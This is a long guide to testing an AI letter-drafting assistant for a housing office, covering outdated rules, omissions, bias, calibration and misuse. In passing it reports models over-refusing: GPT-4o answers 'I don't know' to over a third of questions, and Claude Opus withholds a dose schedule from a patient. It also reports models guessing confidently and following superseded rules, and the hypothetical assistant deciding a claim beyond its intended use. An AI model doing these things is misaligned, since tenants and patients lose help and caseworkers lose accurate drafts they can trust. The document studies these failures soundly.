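The office can run the same test on a small scale. The reviewers pick some rules that changed at the last update and have the assistant draft each letter three times: once with the old rule, once with the new rule and once with both. The third draft best reflects ordinary working conditions, in which someone has added the new rules and forgotten to remove the old ones.

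An audit of document age is less work, but it has to record the right dates. For each document, the office needs the day it took effect, the day it stopped applying and the name of the person who last confirmed those dates. The date on the computer file is unreliable because uploading last year's rules again gives them today's date. Age alone also doesn't show whether a document is out of date, since a ten-year-old definition of "tenant" may still apply when a three-month-old table of payment rates no longer does.

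The system can also pick up old rules from tenants' letters, because tenants often quote rules and some of those will be last year's. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 3,050 questions about customs rules that the Government of Bangladesh issued and amended between 1969 and 2025. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 68.5 per cent across eight kinds of task, even with the right source documents in the prompt. On the task where the prompt also stated a wrong version of the rule, no model got more than 27.6 per cent right. The documents mix Bangla and English and use two calendars, and an answer with the wrong date usually scored nothing, so models may well do better on the housing office's rules. The test drafts should still include replies to a few letters that quote old rules.

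### When the search picks the wrong version

Search software of this kind usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two versions of a rule mean nearly the same thing, so their numbers are about equally close to the question's, and the date or version number has little effect on the ranking.

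*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a library for building AI models. When the researchers asked about a setting in version 2.0, the search ranked the page for that version last of seven. Version 2.0 doesn't have the setting, so the pages for later versions, which describe it, looked more relevant. Similarity scores can just as easily rank an older page above a newer one, such as by putting last quarter's rent rules first.

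They also tested four language models on 547 questions about 355 dated versions of five amended UK Acts. The models answered between 21 and 26 per cent correctly with ordinary retrieval, and between 68 and 75 per cent with a system that tracks versions and the changes between them. Most of the questions were written to depend on versions, so these results do not show typical failure rates.

Most of that system's improvement came from a simple filter that identified the right version and searched only within it. On software documents, with one model, ordinary retrieval reached 40.5 per cent, the filter alone 85.5 per cent, and the full system 94.4 per cent. The full system's further gain was mainly on questions about what had changed between versions, which few tenants ask. An office with four sets of rules a year could get much of the benefit by keeping one folder per quarter and having the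 software choose the folder by date.

The assistant should choose which rules to apply by the date of the decision, which may differ from the date of the letter. A tenant who questions a decision from last quarter needs an explanation under last quarter's rules. If the office has deleted them, the assistant will either apply the new rules to an old decision or write from memory. Memory is unreliable here, since Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy on superseded guidance was only 25 to 54 per cent of their accuracy on current guidance, even when the question named the year. The reviewers should therefore test some letters for which the old rule is correct.

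### A world that changed after the test

All 600 drafts use one quarter's rules, so they can't show how the system will perform when the rules change on the first day of the next quarter. The office can test this in advance by loading the next quarter's rules into a copy of the system, moving the copy's date forward and drafting some of the same letters again. It should then run a smaller test each quarter after the actual change.

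Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to medicine in *LiveMedBench*, which collects new cases from online medical communities every week. Of the 38 models they tested, 84 per cent did worse on cases from after their training cutoff. Some of that drop may come from models having seen the older cases in training rather than from changes in medicine. Either way, a reviewer who uses only old cases will get too favourable a result.

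### Why omissions are hard to see

When a draft omits the appeal deadline, the omission leaves no incorrect text for the caseworker to notice, so she has to remember on her own that a deadline belongs there. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adds that people come to trust a generally accurate system, and that a trusted but incomplete answer looks exactly like a complete one.

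A missing detail is a failure only if the reader needed it, so a reviewer can't find omissions by listing everything in the source that is missing from the output. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), the doctors' notes had a median length of about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235, so most of each note was missing, as it should be in a summary. Which details are needed depends on the reader, since a family doctor arranging follow-up needs different ones from a billing clerk.

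Researchers often skip this step. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies. Only 16 named the intended reader, and only one analysed the risks to patients' safety.

What a model leaves out can also depend on how someone asks. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) had Claude Opus respond to a patient who had ten days of a sedative left, could not see a psychiatrist for six weeks and wanted a schedule for reducing the dose safely. All five responses warned against stopping suddenly, but none gave a schedule. When a psychiatrist appeared to ask about the same situation, all five responses gave one. The two prompts also differed in wording and detail, so the comparison can't show how much the asker's profession mattered. Reviewers should therefore test with requests as caseworkers actually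 type them, because a carefully worded request from the project team may get a fuller letter.

### Building a list of required content

The reviewers need to write down what each letter must contain before they see any drafts, because a fluent draft can seem complete when it isn't. They can start with what the tenant has to do next, then add what the law requires and what people have complained was missing from past letters. The adviser from the tenants' charity should check the list.

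Wu and colleagues did this on a large scale for 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Eight language models suggested 17,278 possible actions, good and bad, which physicians reduced to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A response made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher. Leaving out an action rated in the middle of the scale did not count as an error, because such actions were optional.

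For the housing office, a list for decision letters might look like this:

| Required content | Which letters need it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and the amount | All | The draft fails |
| The reason, with the facts the office relied on | All | The draft fails |
| How to appeal, and the last date for doing so | All | The draft fails |
| Which documents to send, and by when | Those where documents are missing | The draft fails |
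| The hardship fund | Those that reduce or end support | The draft fails |
| Where to get help with reading the letter | All | The caseworker adds it |

Reviewers mark each item as present, partly present or absent. If a draft says "You have the right to appeal" but gives no date, they mark the item as partly present and fail the draft, because the tenant could miss the deadline. A letter with five of its six items scores 83 per cent, which sounds good even if the tenant loses her chance to appeal because of the missing item. The percentage is useful only for comparing versions of the assistant.

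Gringras's results are a good reason not to ask a person or a second AI model simply whether each draft is complete, though that may seem quicker. He scored responses with both an overall scale for the harm done by omissions and a structured review that also went through six to eight critical actions for each case. Of the 551 responses in which the structured review found harm from an omission, the overall score showed none in 477, or 86.6 per cent. Replacing the automated scorer would not have helped much, because physicians who used the same overall scale agreed with the scorer about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the scale, which limited the harm score of any refusal that directed the person to usable help.

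The structured review was an imperfect standard because one of the AI models under test carried it out, and its results were inconsistent. The model labelled 329 responses as covering every critical action, but its item-by-item marks recorded at least one miss in 98 of them. The housing office should therefore use the marks for individual items and ignore any overall verdict.

### How often systems leave things out

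Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the doctors' notes from 100 random visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Two emergency physicians in training checked every summary for inaccurate, invented and missing information.

| Share of summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Invented detail | 64% | 42% |
| Relevant omission | 50% | 47% |

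The better model made far fewer inaccurate statements but left things out almost as often. Its summaries were about a third shorter, which may be part of the reason. Findings from the physical examination were the most common omission. Most could have done little harm, but a senior physician judged that two of GPT-4's omissions could have contributed to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and another left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

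Both models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about a current system. Wu and colleagues ran their automated tests in May and June 2026, on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following the advice as given could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors overall, and a larger share in weaker systems than in stronger ones.

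These rates describe the harm that could result if a doctor followed the advice without adding anything. The automated scorer also often counted an action as missing when the response implied it but didn't state it. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so incomplete advice was still better than none.

It is hard to tell from the two studies how much newer models have improved, because the first counted every relevant omission in a summary and the second counted severe errors in medical advice. In both, omissions remained frequent in systems that were otherwise fairly accurate. The study of 12,999 annotated sentences from clinical notes also found a higher rate of omission than of invention. A supplier's claim that a new model "hallucinates less" is therefore no evidence that it omits less.

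### Fuller letters and what readers skip

Asking a system for more complete outputs can help or hurt. Wu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for thorough advice in either 200 or 500 words. It improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because their makers had already tuned them for the task. An instruction to "include everything relevant" therefore needs testing like any other change.

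Even when an output is complete, the person using it may leave out part of it. In the same study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions from the model. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than either they or the model did. The study doesn't establish why they left suggestions out. They may have disagreed with them or not read that far.

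Tenants may skip more of a longer letter, but none of these studies measured that. The office can test it easily by giving some tenants a short version and others a long one, then asking them what they have to do and by when. If fewer tenants find the deadline in the long version, the extra paragraphs have made the letter worse, even though it scores higher on the checklist. A reasonable design puts the required items at the top, in the order the tenant needs them, and moves background to a second page.

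### Comparing the controls

**Displayed dates** are easy to add, and they help people more than they help models. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the rule changed. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the rule stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. So the label "in force from 1 April to 30 June" is much better than "published in March", both for the model and for the caseworker who checks the draft.

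**Expiry rules** remove a document from the search on a set date, so they don't rely on the model to detect old documents. The office has to decide how long each kind of document lasts. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts questions by how often their answers change, and the office could sort its documents the same way. Payment rates would expire every quarter and contact details perhaps every year, while definitions would stay until amended. Expiry is safer than moving newer documents up the search results. When Ahmed and colleagues tried reordering results this way, it reduced the harm from old documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points if the dates were accurate, but could favour old documents if the dates were wrong. Expiry also relies on accurate dates, but an office with one rule change a quarter can check them by hand.

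**Required fields** guard against omissions. The software takes the amount, the appeal deadline and the list of missing documents from the case system, puts them in fixed places in the letter and blocks any letter with a blank field. This works well for items that every letter needs, but less well for items that depend on the tenant's circumstances, such as the hardship fund, unless somebody has written the condition into the software. Required fields also don't protect against old rules, because a field can contain last quarter's deadline.

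**Refusal** means that the assistant produces no draft when it has no current source. The software should make this decision rather than the model, because Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as superseded and followed it anyway. Too much caution is also a problem. In Guan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the superseded answer to only 7.59 per cent of questions, but it chose "I don't know" for 36.67 per cent and got just 44.95 per cent right. GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know" and got 71.11 per cent right, but it gave the superseded answer more than twice as often. A refusal can leave a tenant with no letter at all, which is the largest omission, so each refusal should go straight to a caseworker with the reason attached.

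For the housing office, expiry dates with refusal as a fallback would suit most of the twelve out-of-date drafts, and required fields would suit many of the ten incomplete ones. The office should then test the changed system on new letters as well as the original 600, because it chose these controls by studying the 28 drafts that went wrong.

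## Checking for biased and overconfident outputs

In the housing office's invented test, the assistant got 28 of 600 draft letters wrong, or 4.7 per cent. That average could hide a group of tenants for whom the assistant works badly, or a set of drafts that look more reliable than they are. Using the same 600 drafts, the reviewers compare error rates across groups of people to check for bias, and across levels of expressed certainty to check for overconfidence.

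### Three forms of bias

| Form | What it could look like at the housing office | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates | Tenants who write in Somali get more letters with a wrong rule | Compare error rates between groups |
| Unequal treatment | Two tenants with the same file get different letters because their names differ | Change only the name and compare the drafts |
| Stereotyped content | A letter to a single mother adds advice on budgeting that she didn't ask for | Read the drafts, and count words and topics across many of them |

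*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses an exact definition of equal treatment, called counterfactual fairness, from Kusner and colleagues. A system is counterfactually fair to a person if the probability of every possible output stays the same when only that person's gender, race or other protected attribute changes.

Stereotyped content can be harmful even if the tenant still gets the right amount of money. Researchers call unfair wording a representational harm and an unfair share of services or money an allocational harm, but the first can lead to the second. Rickman is concerned about summaries of care records. Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's health problems could lead to her getting less care.

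### When fairness measures conflict

Suppose the office also considers a tool that flags files that are missing a document. It tries the tool on two groups of 100 tenants each. In group A, 50 files lack a document, and in group B, 20 do. The tool catches 80 per cent of the incomplete files in each group and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the complete ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete files | 50 | 20 |
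| Incomplete files flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Complete files flagged by mistake | 10 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

A flag is correct 80% of the time for group A but only 50% of the time for group B, even though the error rates are the same in both groups. Staff who trust every flag equally will often ask people in group B for papers those people have already sent.

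The office could require that a flag be equally likely to be correct in either group. If the tool still catches 16 incomplete files in group B, it can wrongly flag only four of the 80 complete ones, or 5 per cent. A tenant with a complete file would then be four times as likely to get a needless request in group A as in group B. A third kind of equality, flagging the same share of each group, would ignore that group A has more incomplete files.

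The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of files that really are incomplete. In that situation, a tool that makes some false flags can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags across groups. The reviewers therefore have to choose a measure, preferably before they see results, by asking whom each mistake would harm. The draft letters are an easier case because every tenant needs a correct one, so the share of wrong letters in each group is a sensible measure.

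### Comparing error rates between groups

The subgroup test uses drafts that the reviewers have already marked.

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to find a gap by trying enough groups.
2. Make sure each group has enough drafts. If a random sample contains too few from a small group, add more from that group and leave the extras out of the overall error rate.
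3. Hide the group from whoever marks the drafts, as far as the text allows.
4. Calculate each group's error rate, the difference between them and an interval around the difference.
5. Compare similar letters, in case the groups differ in what they ask about.

The housing office compares enquiries in English with enquiries in other languages. It finds 12 errors in 400 drafts for English (3 per cent) and 16 in 200 for other languages (8 per cent), a gap of 5 percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval gives

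5 ± 1.96 × √(3 × 97 / 400 + 8 × 92 / 200) ≈ 5 ± 4.1

or roughly 1 to 9 points. A gap of zero is therefore an unlikely explanation for these results, but the test can't distinguish a small problem from a very serious one. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many drafts.

"Other languages" is also a crude group. The errors might all come from one language, and the sample may be too small to show it. If 20 of the drafts answered enquiries in Polish and none was wrong, the true error rate for Polish could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

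The fifth step may explain the gap. Perhaps tenants who write in other languages ask more often about exceptions to the rules, which the assistant gets wrong for everybody. The office would then work on the exceptions before translation. Those tenants would still be getting more than twice as many wrong letters in the meantime, so the gap belongs on the worksheet whatever its cause.

### Changing only the name

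The paired-prompt test looks for unequal treatment directly. It comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers matching job applications under different names.

1. Take real enquiries and set aside any that would mean something else if the person changed. Rickman, working with records from a London council, dropped notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body.
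2. Make two versions of each enquiry that differ only in the name or other group marker, and check that nothing else has changed. Rickman had a language model swap the gender in each note, then discarded any pair whose sentences didn't match in number and length. These exclusions, with others for length and duplication, left 617 pairs from 2,030 records.
3. Use many names for each group. With only three or four, an effect of the group looks the same as an effect of those particular names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used at least 670 full names per group.
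4. Add a version with no marker, and run some identical prompts more than once. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend running every version many times and comparing the spread of answers, since a model can give two answers to the same prompt.
5. Compare the outputs pair by pair.

The version with no marker helps show whether one group gains or the other loses. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used nameless résumés and found models that scored candidates of both genders lower once a name appeared. Comparing only men with women would have missed this. But a neutral version is hard to write. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, found that entering "Not stated" for sex and race, rather than leaving the fields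 out, changed some models' answers.

For yes-or-no outputs, only the pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to interview candidates in 24,024 pairs with matching qualifications. In 953 pairs it chose only the candidate with a distinctively White name, and in 443 only the one with a distinctively Black name. The gap in interview rates is 510 of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and χ² is about 186. If the name made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time.

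Letters are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers, but reviewers can mark each item on the office's existing checklist of required content in both drafts and count the pairs where, for example, only one draft mentions the hardship fund. If they also use software to judge tone, they should test it first. Rickman tried three tools that score how positive a text is and rejected one because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender changed.

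Swapping names would not explain the gap between languages, so the office could have a translator put 100 English enquiries into the other languages and run both versions through the system. If the translated enquiries produce more wrong drafts, language is causing at least some of the gap.

### Results from hiring, medicine and social care

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured White names. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results were weak. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear racial or gender gap. A reviewer who has read only about older models could easily look for a gap in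 the wrong direction.

Keita and colleagues had five mostly older or smaller models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions, using two descriptions of the recruiter's role. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. But the versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the team gave both versions the same adjectives in 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in one role, but in only one of four in the other. Some of the original gap was therefore due to the adjectives.

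The two studies can both be right, because a system could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. The housing office should test every output that matters to tenants within the full prompt the assistant will use. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

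Saravi and colleagues showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, but the average shifts were small. On a five-step scale of treatment invasiveness, GPT-5.4's largest average shift was 0.052 of a step, for patients described as Hispanic. This is equivalent to the recommendation for one X-ray in 19 moving up a step. The models' diagnoses differed far more from model to model than any model's answers did with stated race or sex, so a clinic's choice of model would matter more than either label. The researchers didn't check which recommendations were correct.

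Emergency cases produced much larger differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients, even though the clinical details were unchanged. Small differences in one medical task are therefore poor evidence that differences will be small in another.

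Rickman's study is the closest to the housing office's work. Of the two 2024 models he tested, Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in its summaries of care records, but Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's. Gemma's summaries of men were also more negative in tone, so a reviewer who looked only at tone might conclude that men were worse off, although women were more likely to lose care. Both models are small and now old, but the difference between them is a good reason to test the exact model the office plans to rent.

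### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. The usual summary is the **expected calibration error** (ECE). Reviewers sort outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

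ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in bin *b*, *n* is the total, *conf_b* is the bin's average confidence and *acc_b* is the share of its outputs that are right.

The assistant puts one of two labels on each draft. It marked 500 drafts "certain", of which 20 were wrong, and 100 drafts "check", of which eight were wrong. Accuracy was therefore 96 per cent and 92 per cent. Labels need numbers before anyone can calculate an ECE, so suppose "certain" means 99 per cent and "check" means 70 per cent:

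(500/600) × |0.99 − 0.96| + (100/600) × |0.70 − 0.92| ≈ 0.062

More than half of this comes from the "check" drafts, which were better than their label suggests. If reviewers keep the signs when they average confidence minus accuracy, the result is about −0.012, and the assistant looks slightly underconfident. Yet it was overconfident in the drafts that staff are most likely to approve without checking closely. Reviewers should look at each bin before they rely on a single figure.

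A system can get a perfect ECE of zero even if its confidence figures don't help identify errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens when a system gives its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. For example, the assistant could put "95.3 per cent" on all 600 drafts, and caseworkers still wouldn't know which 28 were wrong. Reviewers therefore also need to know whether wrong drafts tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

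The **Brier score** partly reflects both. It is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.98 at 99 per cent confidence but only 0.36 at 60 per cent. A system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its answer being right, and the reviewer doesn't have to choose bins.

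### Probabilities, wording and failure to abstain

A system can express too much certainty in three ways, and each needs its own test.

Stated probabilities are the easiest to score. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and reporting 25 per cent confidence. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time.

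The confidence number a model writes may also differ from its internal signal of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this signal was well calibrated in the models it examined, but almost unrelated to the direction that controlled their stated confidence. An office that rents a model usually can't read the internal signal, so it has to test the stated confidence against marked drafts.

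Letters rarely contain probabilities, so readers judge certainty from the wording. "Your support will stop on 1 May" sounds more certain than "your support may stop". Reviewers can mark each important statement as flat or hedged, without knowing whether it is true, and then compare the error rates. If flat statements are wrong as often as hedged ones, readers can't judge accuracy from the wording. It is better to show the doubt to the caseworker on screen, so she can settle it before the letter goes out, than to add "may" to every sentence, because a tenant needs a definite deadline.

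**Failure to abstain** means answering when the right response was "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* ran a similar test on a larger scale, giving 57 models the names of 200 species that don't exist and explicitly allowing the answer "NA". The models still classified the invented species in 33.6 per cent of responses. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. The housing office can copy this test by writing enquiries about grants that don't exist and counting how many drafts explain how to apply.

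How readily newer models abstain depends on who made them. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12 per cent of questions wrongly. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers in only 4 per cent of such cases, the lowest rate on the test. The next lowest rate, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model. A model can keep this rate low by declining most questions, so a reviewer should ask for accuracy as well.

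### Why scoring can teach models to guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason models guess confidently when they are unsure. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they tend to keep whatever raises scores. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

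They also tried a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, answering once | Wrong, answering once | Right, with the remedy | Wrong, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
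| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Wrong answers fell sharply, but so did accuracy, and a developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would reject the remedy.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the cost of a mistake in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

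p > L / (1 + L)

For answering to be worthwhile, a model needs to be more than 75 per cent sure when the penalty for a wrong answer is three points, and more than 90 per cent sure when it is nine. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Each scored below zero at both penalties, which is worse than never answering.

The incentive to guess follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to establish how much of models' actual guessing comes from it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some direct evidence that the incentive contributes, because giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" in training cut their wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. But scoring isn't the only cause. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model will tend to make mistakes about facts that appear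 only once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. A city's rent rules could well be such facts.

The housing office can't change how the supplier trained the model, but it can avoid rewarding guesses in its own comparisons. If it compares two models only by the share of enquiries they answer correctly, it will favour the one that guesses. It should count wrong drafts and refusals separately and decide how many refusals it would accept to avoid one wrong letter.

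### What the "certain" label does to checking

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which is another reason models sound sure. This evidence is about raters, and a caseworker with a tenant's file in front of her may be more careful. Still, a label that reads "certain" could lead her to check a draft less closely, even though the intended use is for her to compare every draft with the file.

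At the housing office, it would be a mistake for a caseworker to closely read only the drafts marked "check". Drafts marked "certain" had a lower error rate, at 4 per cent compared with 8, but there were five times as many of them, so they contained 20 of the 28 errors. Her close reading would find at most the other eight. She might catch some of the 20 anyway, but a separate test would be needed to find out how many. The labels may not even be informative, because the 4-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about −2 to 10, which includes zero.

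Better labels are possible. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model on its stated confidence moved most of its errors from high-confidence answers to low-confidence ones without making its reasoning less accurate. The office can't retrain a rented model, but it could have the assistant draft each letter twice and mark it "check" whenever the two drafts differ on a rule, an amount or a date. This method would miss any error that appears in both drafts, such as one caused by an outdated rule in the folder. Until a new label has passed a test on fresh letters, the office would do better to remove "certain" from the screen.

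The reviewers should also count the labels separately for each language. In the dental study, changing the patient's race on the same X-ray shifted the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported in their diagnoses. If the assistant marks wrong drafts "certain" more often when the enquiry is in another language, the tenants whose drafts are wrong most often will also get the least checking.

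## Checking for misuse

A caseworker at the hypothetical housing office asks the assistant for a decision letter to a tenant who has applied for rent support, although nobody has yet decided whether the tenant qualifies. The assistant drafts a clear letter turning the tenant down. The caseworker sees nothing wrong with it and sends it.

Even if the draft is right, the assistant has now decided a claim, which the statement of intended use rules out, and the caseworker had no decision of her own to compare with the draft. The test result of 28 wrong drafts in 600 doesn't show how often the assistant would decide claims wrongly, because the reviewers were testing letters, not decisions.

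### Three cases of misuse

**Misplaced reliance** means using a correct output for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, Raji and colleagues note that people could misuse their smile detector by confusing smiling with feeling good. Even if the detector found every smile, a shop that used it to measure customers' happiness could draw the wrong conclusions.

**A lost caveat** is a warning that somebody drops when passing an output on. The assistant might note on screen that an amount is provisional because a payslip is missing. If the caseworker emails the landlord only the amount, the landlord will take it as final.

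**Deliberate misuse** means trying to get an output that helps harm someone. It needs different evidence and controls, which this section covers later.

A review should cover misplaced reliance and lost caveats even when the model performs as designed. A tenant whom the office wrongly refuses loses the same money whether the cause was an outdated rule in the folder or a good letter used for the wrong purpose. A better model won't prevent such misuse and may make it more likely, because caseworkers will have more reason to trust it with decisions as well as letters.

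### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Nobody can list every way people might misuse a product, so product safety practice concentrates on **reasonably foreseeable misuse**. For example, a chair maker can predict that people will stand on a chair to change a light bulb, and can make it stable enough for that.

Makers of medical devices learned to look for misuse partly from disasters. Raji and colleagues trace the industry's audits to cases in which devices such as infusion pumps failed or people misused them. US law now requires these makers to keep design procedures that anticipate risks and aim to reduce them as far as reasonably practicable.

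The European Union's AI Act uses the same standard. *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse can therefore occur without anyone being careless, for example if a payments program later reads amounts straight from the assistant's drafts, so that the drafts become decisions automatically.

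The same article defines the intended purpose by the maker's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier whose brochure promises "faster decisions" would therefore struggle to argue that using the system to make decisions is misuse. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces the idea to EU product safety law and notes that it fits general chatbots awkwardly because they have no single purpose.

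The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires makers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. They should remove risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It is somewhat unclear how much they must do about misuse, because one clause ties the required measures to risks identified for the system's intended purpose, while another covers every risk evaluated.

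The European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says makers should describe the risks of foreseeable misuse in the instructions for use. It doesn't require them to retrain the system specifically to deal with misuse, but it encourages them to consider doing so.

### Medical questions to general chatbots

ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, ranks health technology hazards each year, and *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* puts chatbot misuse first for 2026. ECRI is concerned that patients and clinicians take medical questions to tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which nobody has validated for healthcare. ECRI asked one chatbot whether a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of a patient's body during electrosurgery, could go over the shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly answered yes, and following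 that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

Experts used their judgement to make the ranking, drawing on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests, so it is not a count of injuries. ECRI's examples are all bad answers, which makes it hard to separate harm caused by misuse from harm caused by error. A correct answer can also cause harm, for instance if a patient with kidney disease takes a dose that is right for most adults. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* adds that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not those designed for health.

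It is easier to show that the use was foreseeable. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, and that more than 40 million people asked about it every day. By July, more than 300 million people a week were asking health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These figures measure use rather than harm, and they include questions about things like insurance and preparing for appointments, but a maker that has them can foresee that people will ask medical questions.

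Many of the answers probably reach the patient second-hand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's healthcare. A daughter may read that her father's pain is probably a strained muscle and that he should see a doctor if it gets worse, but tell him only the first part. The estimate doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that reviewers should test which parts of an answer are left out when one person retells it to another.

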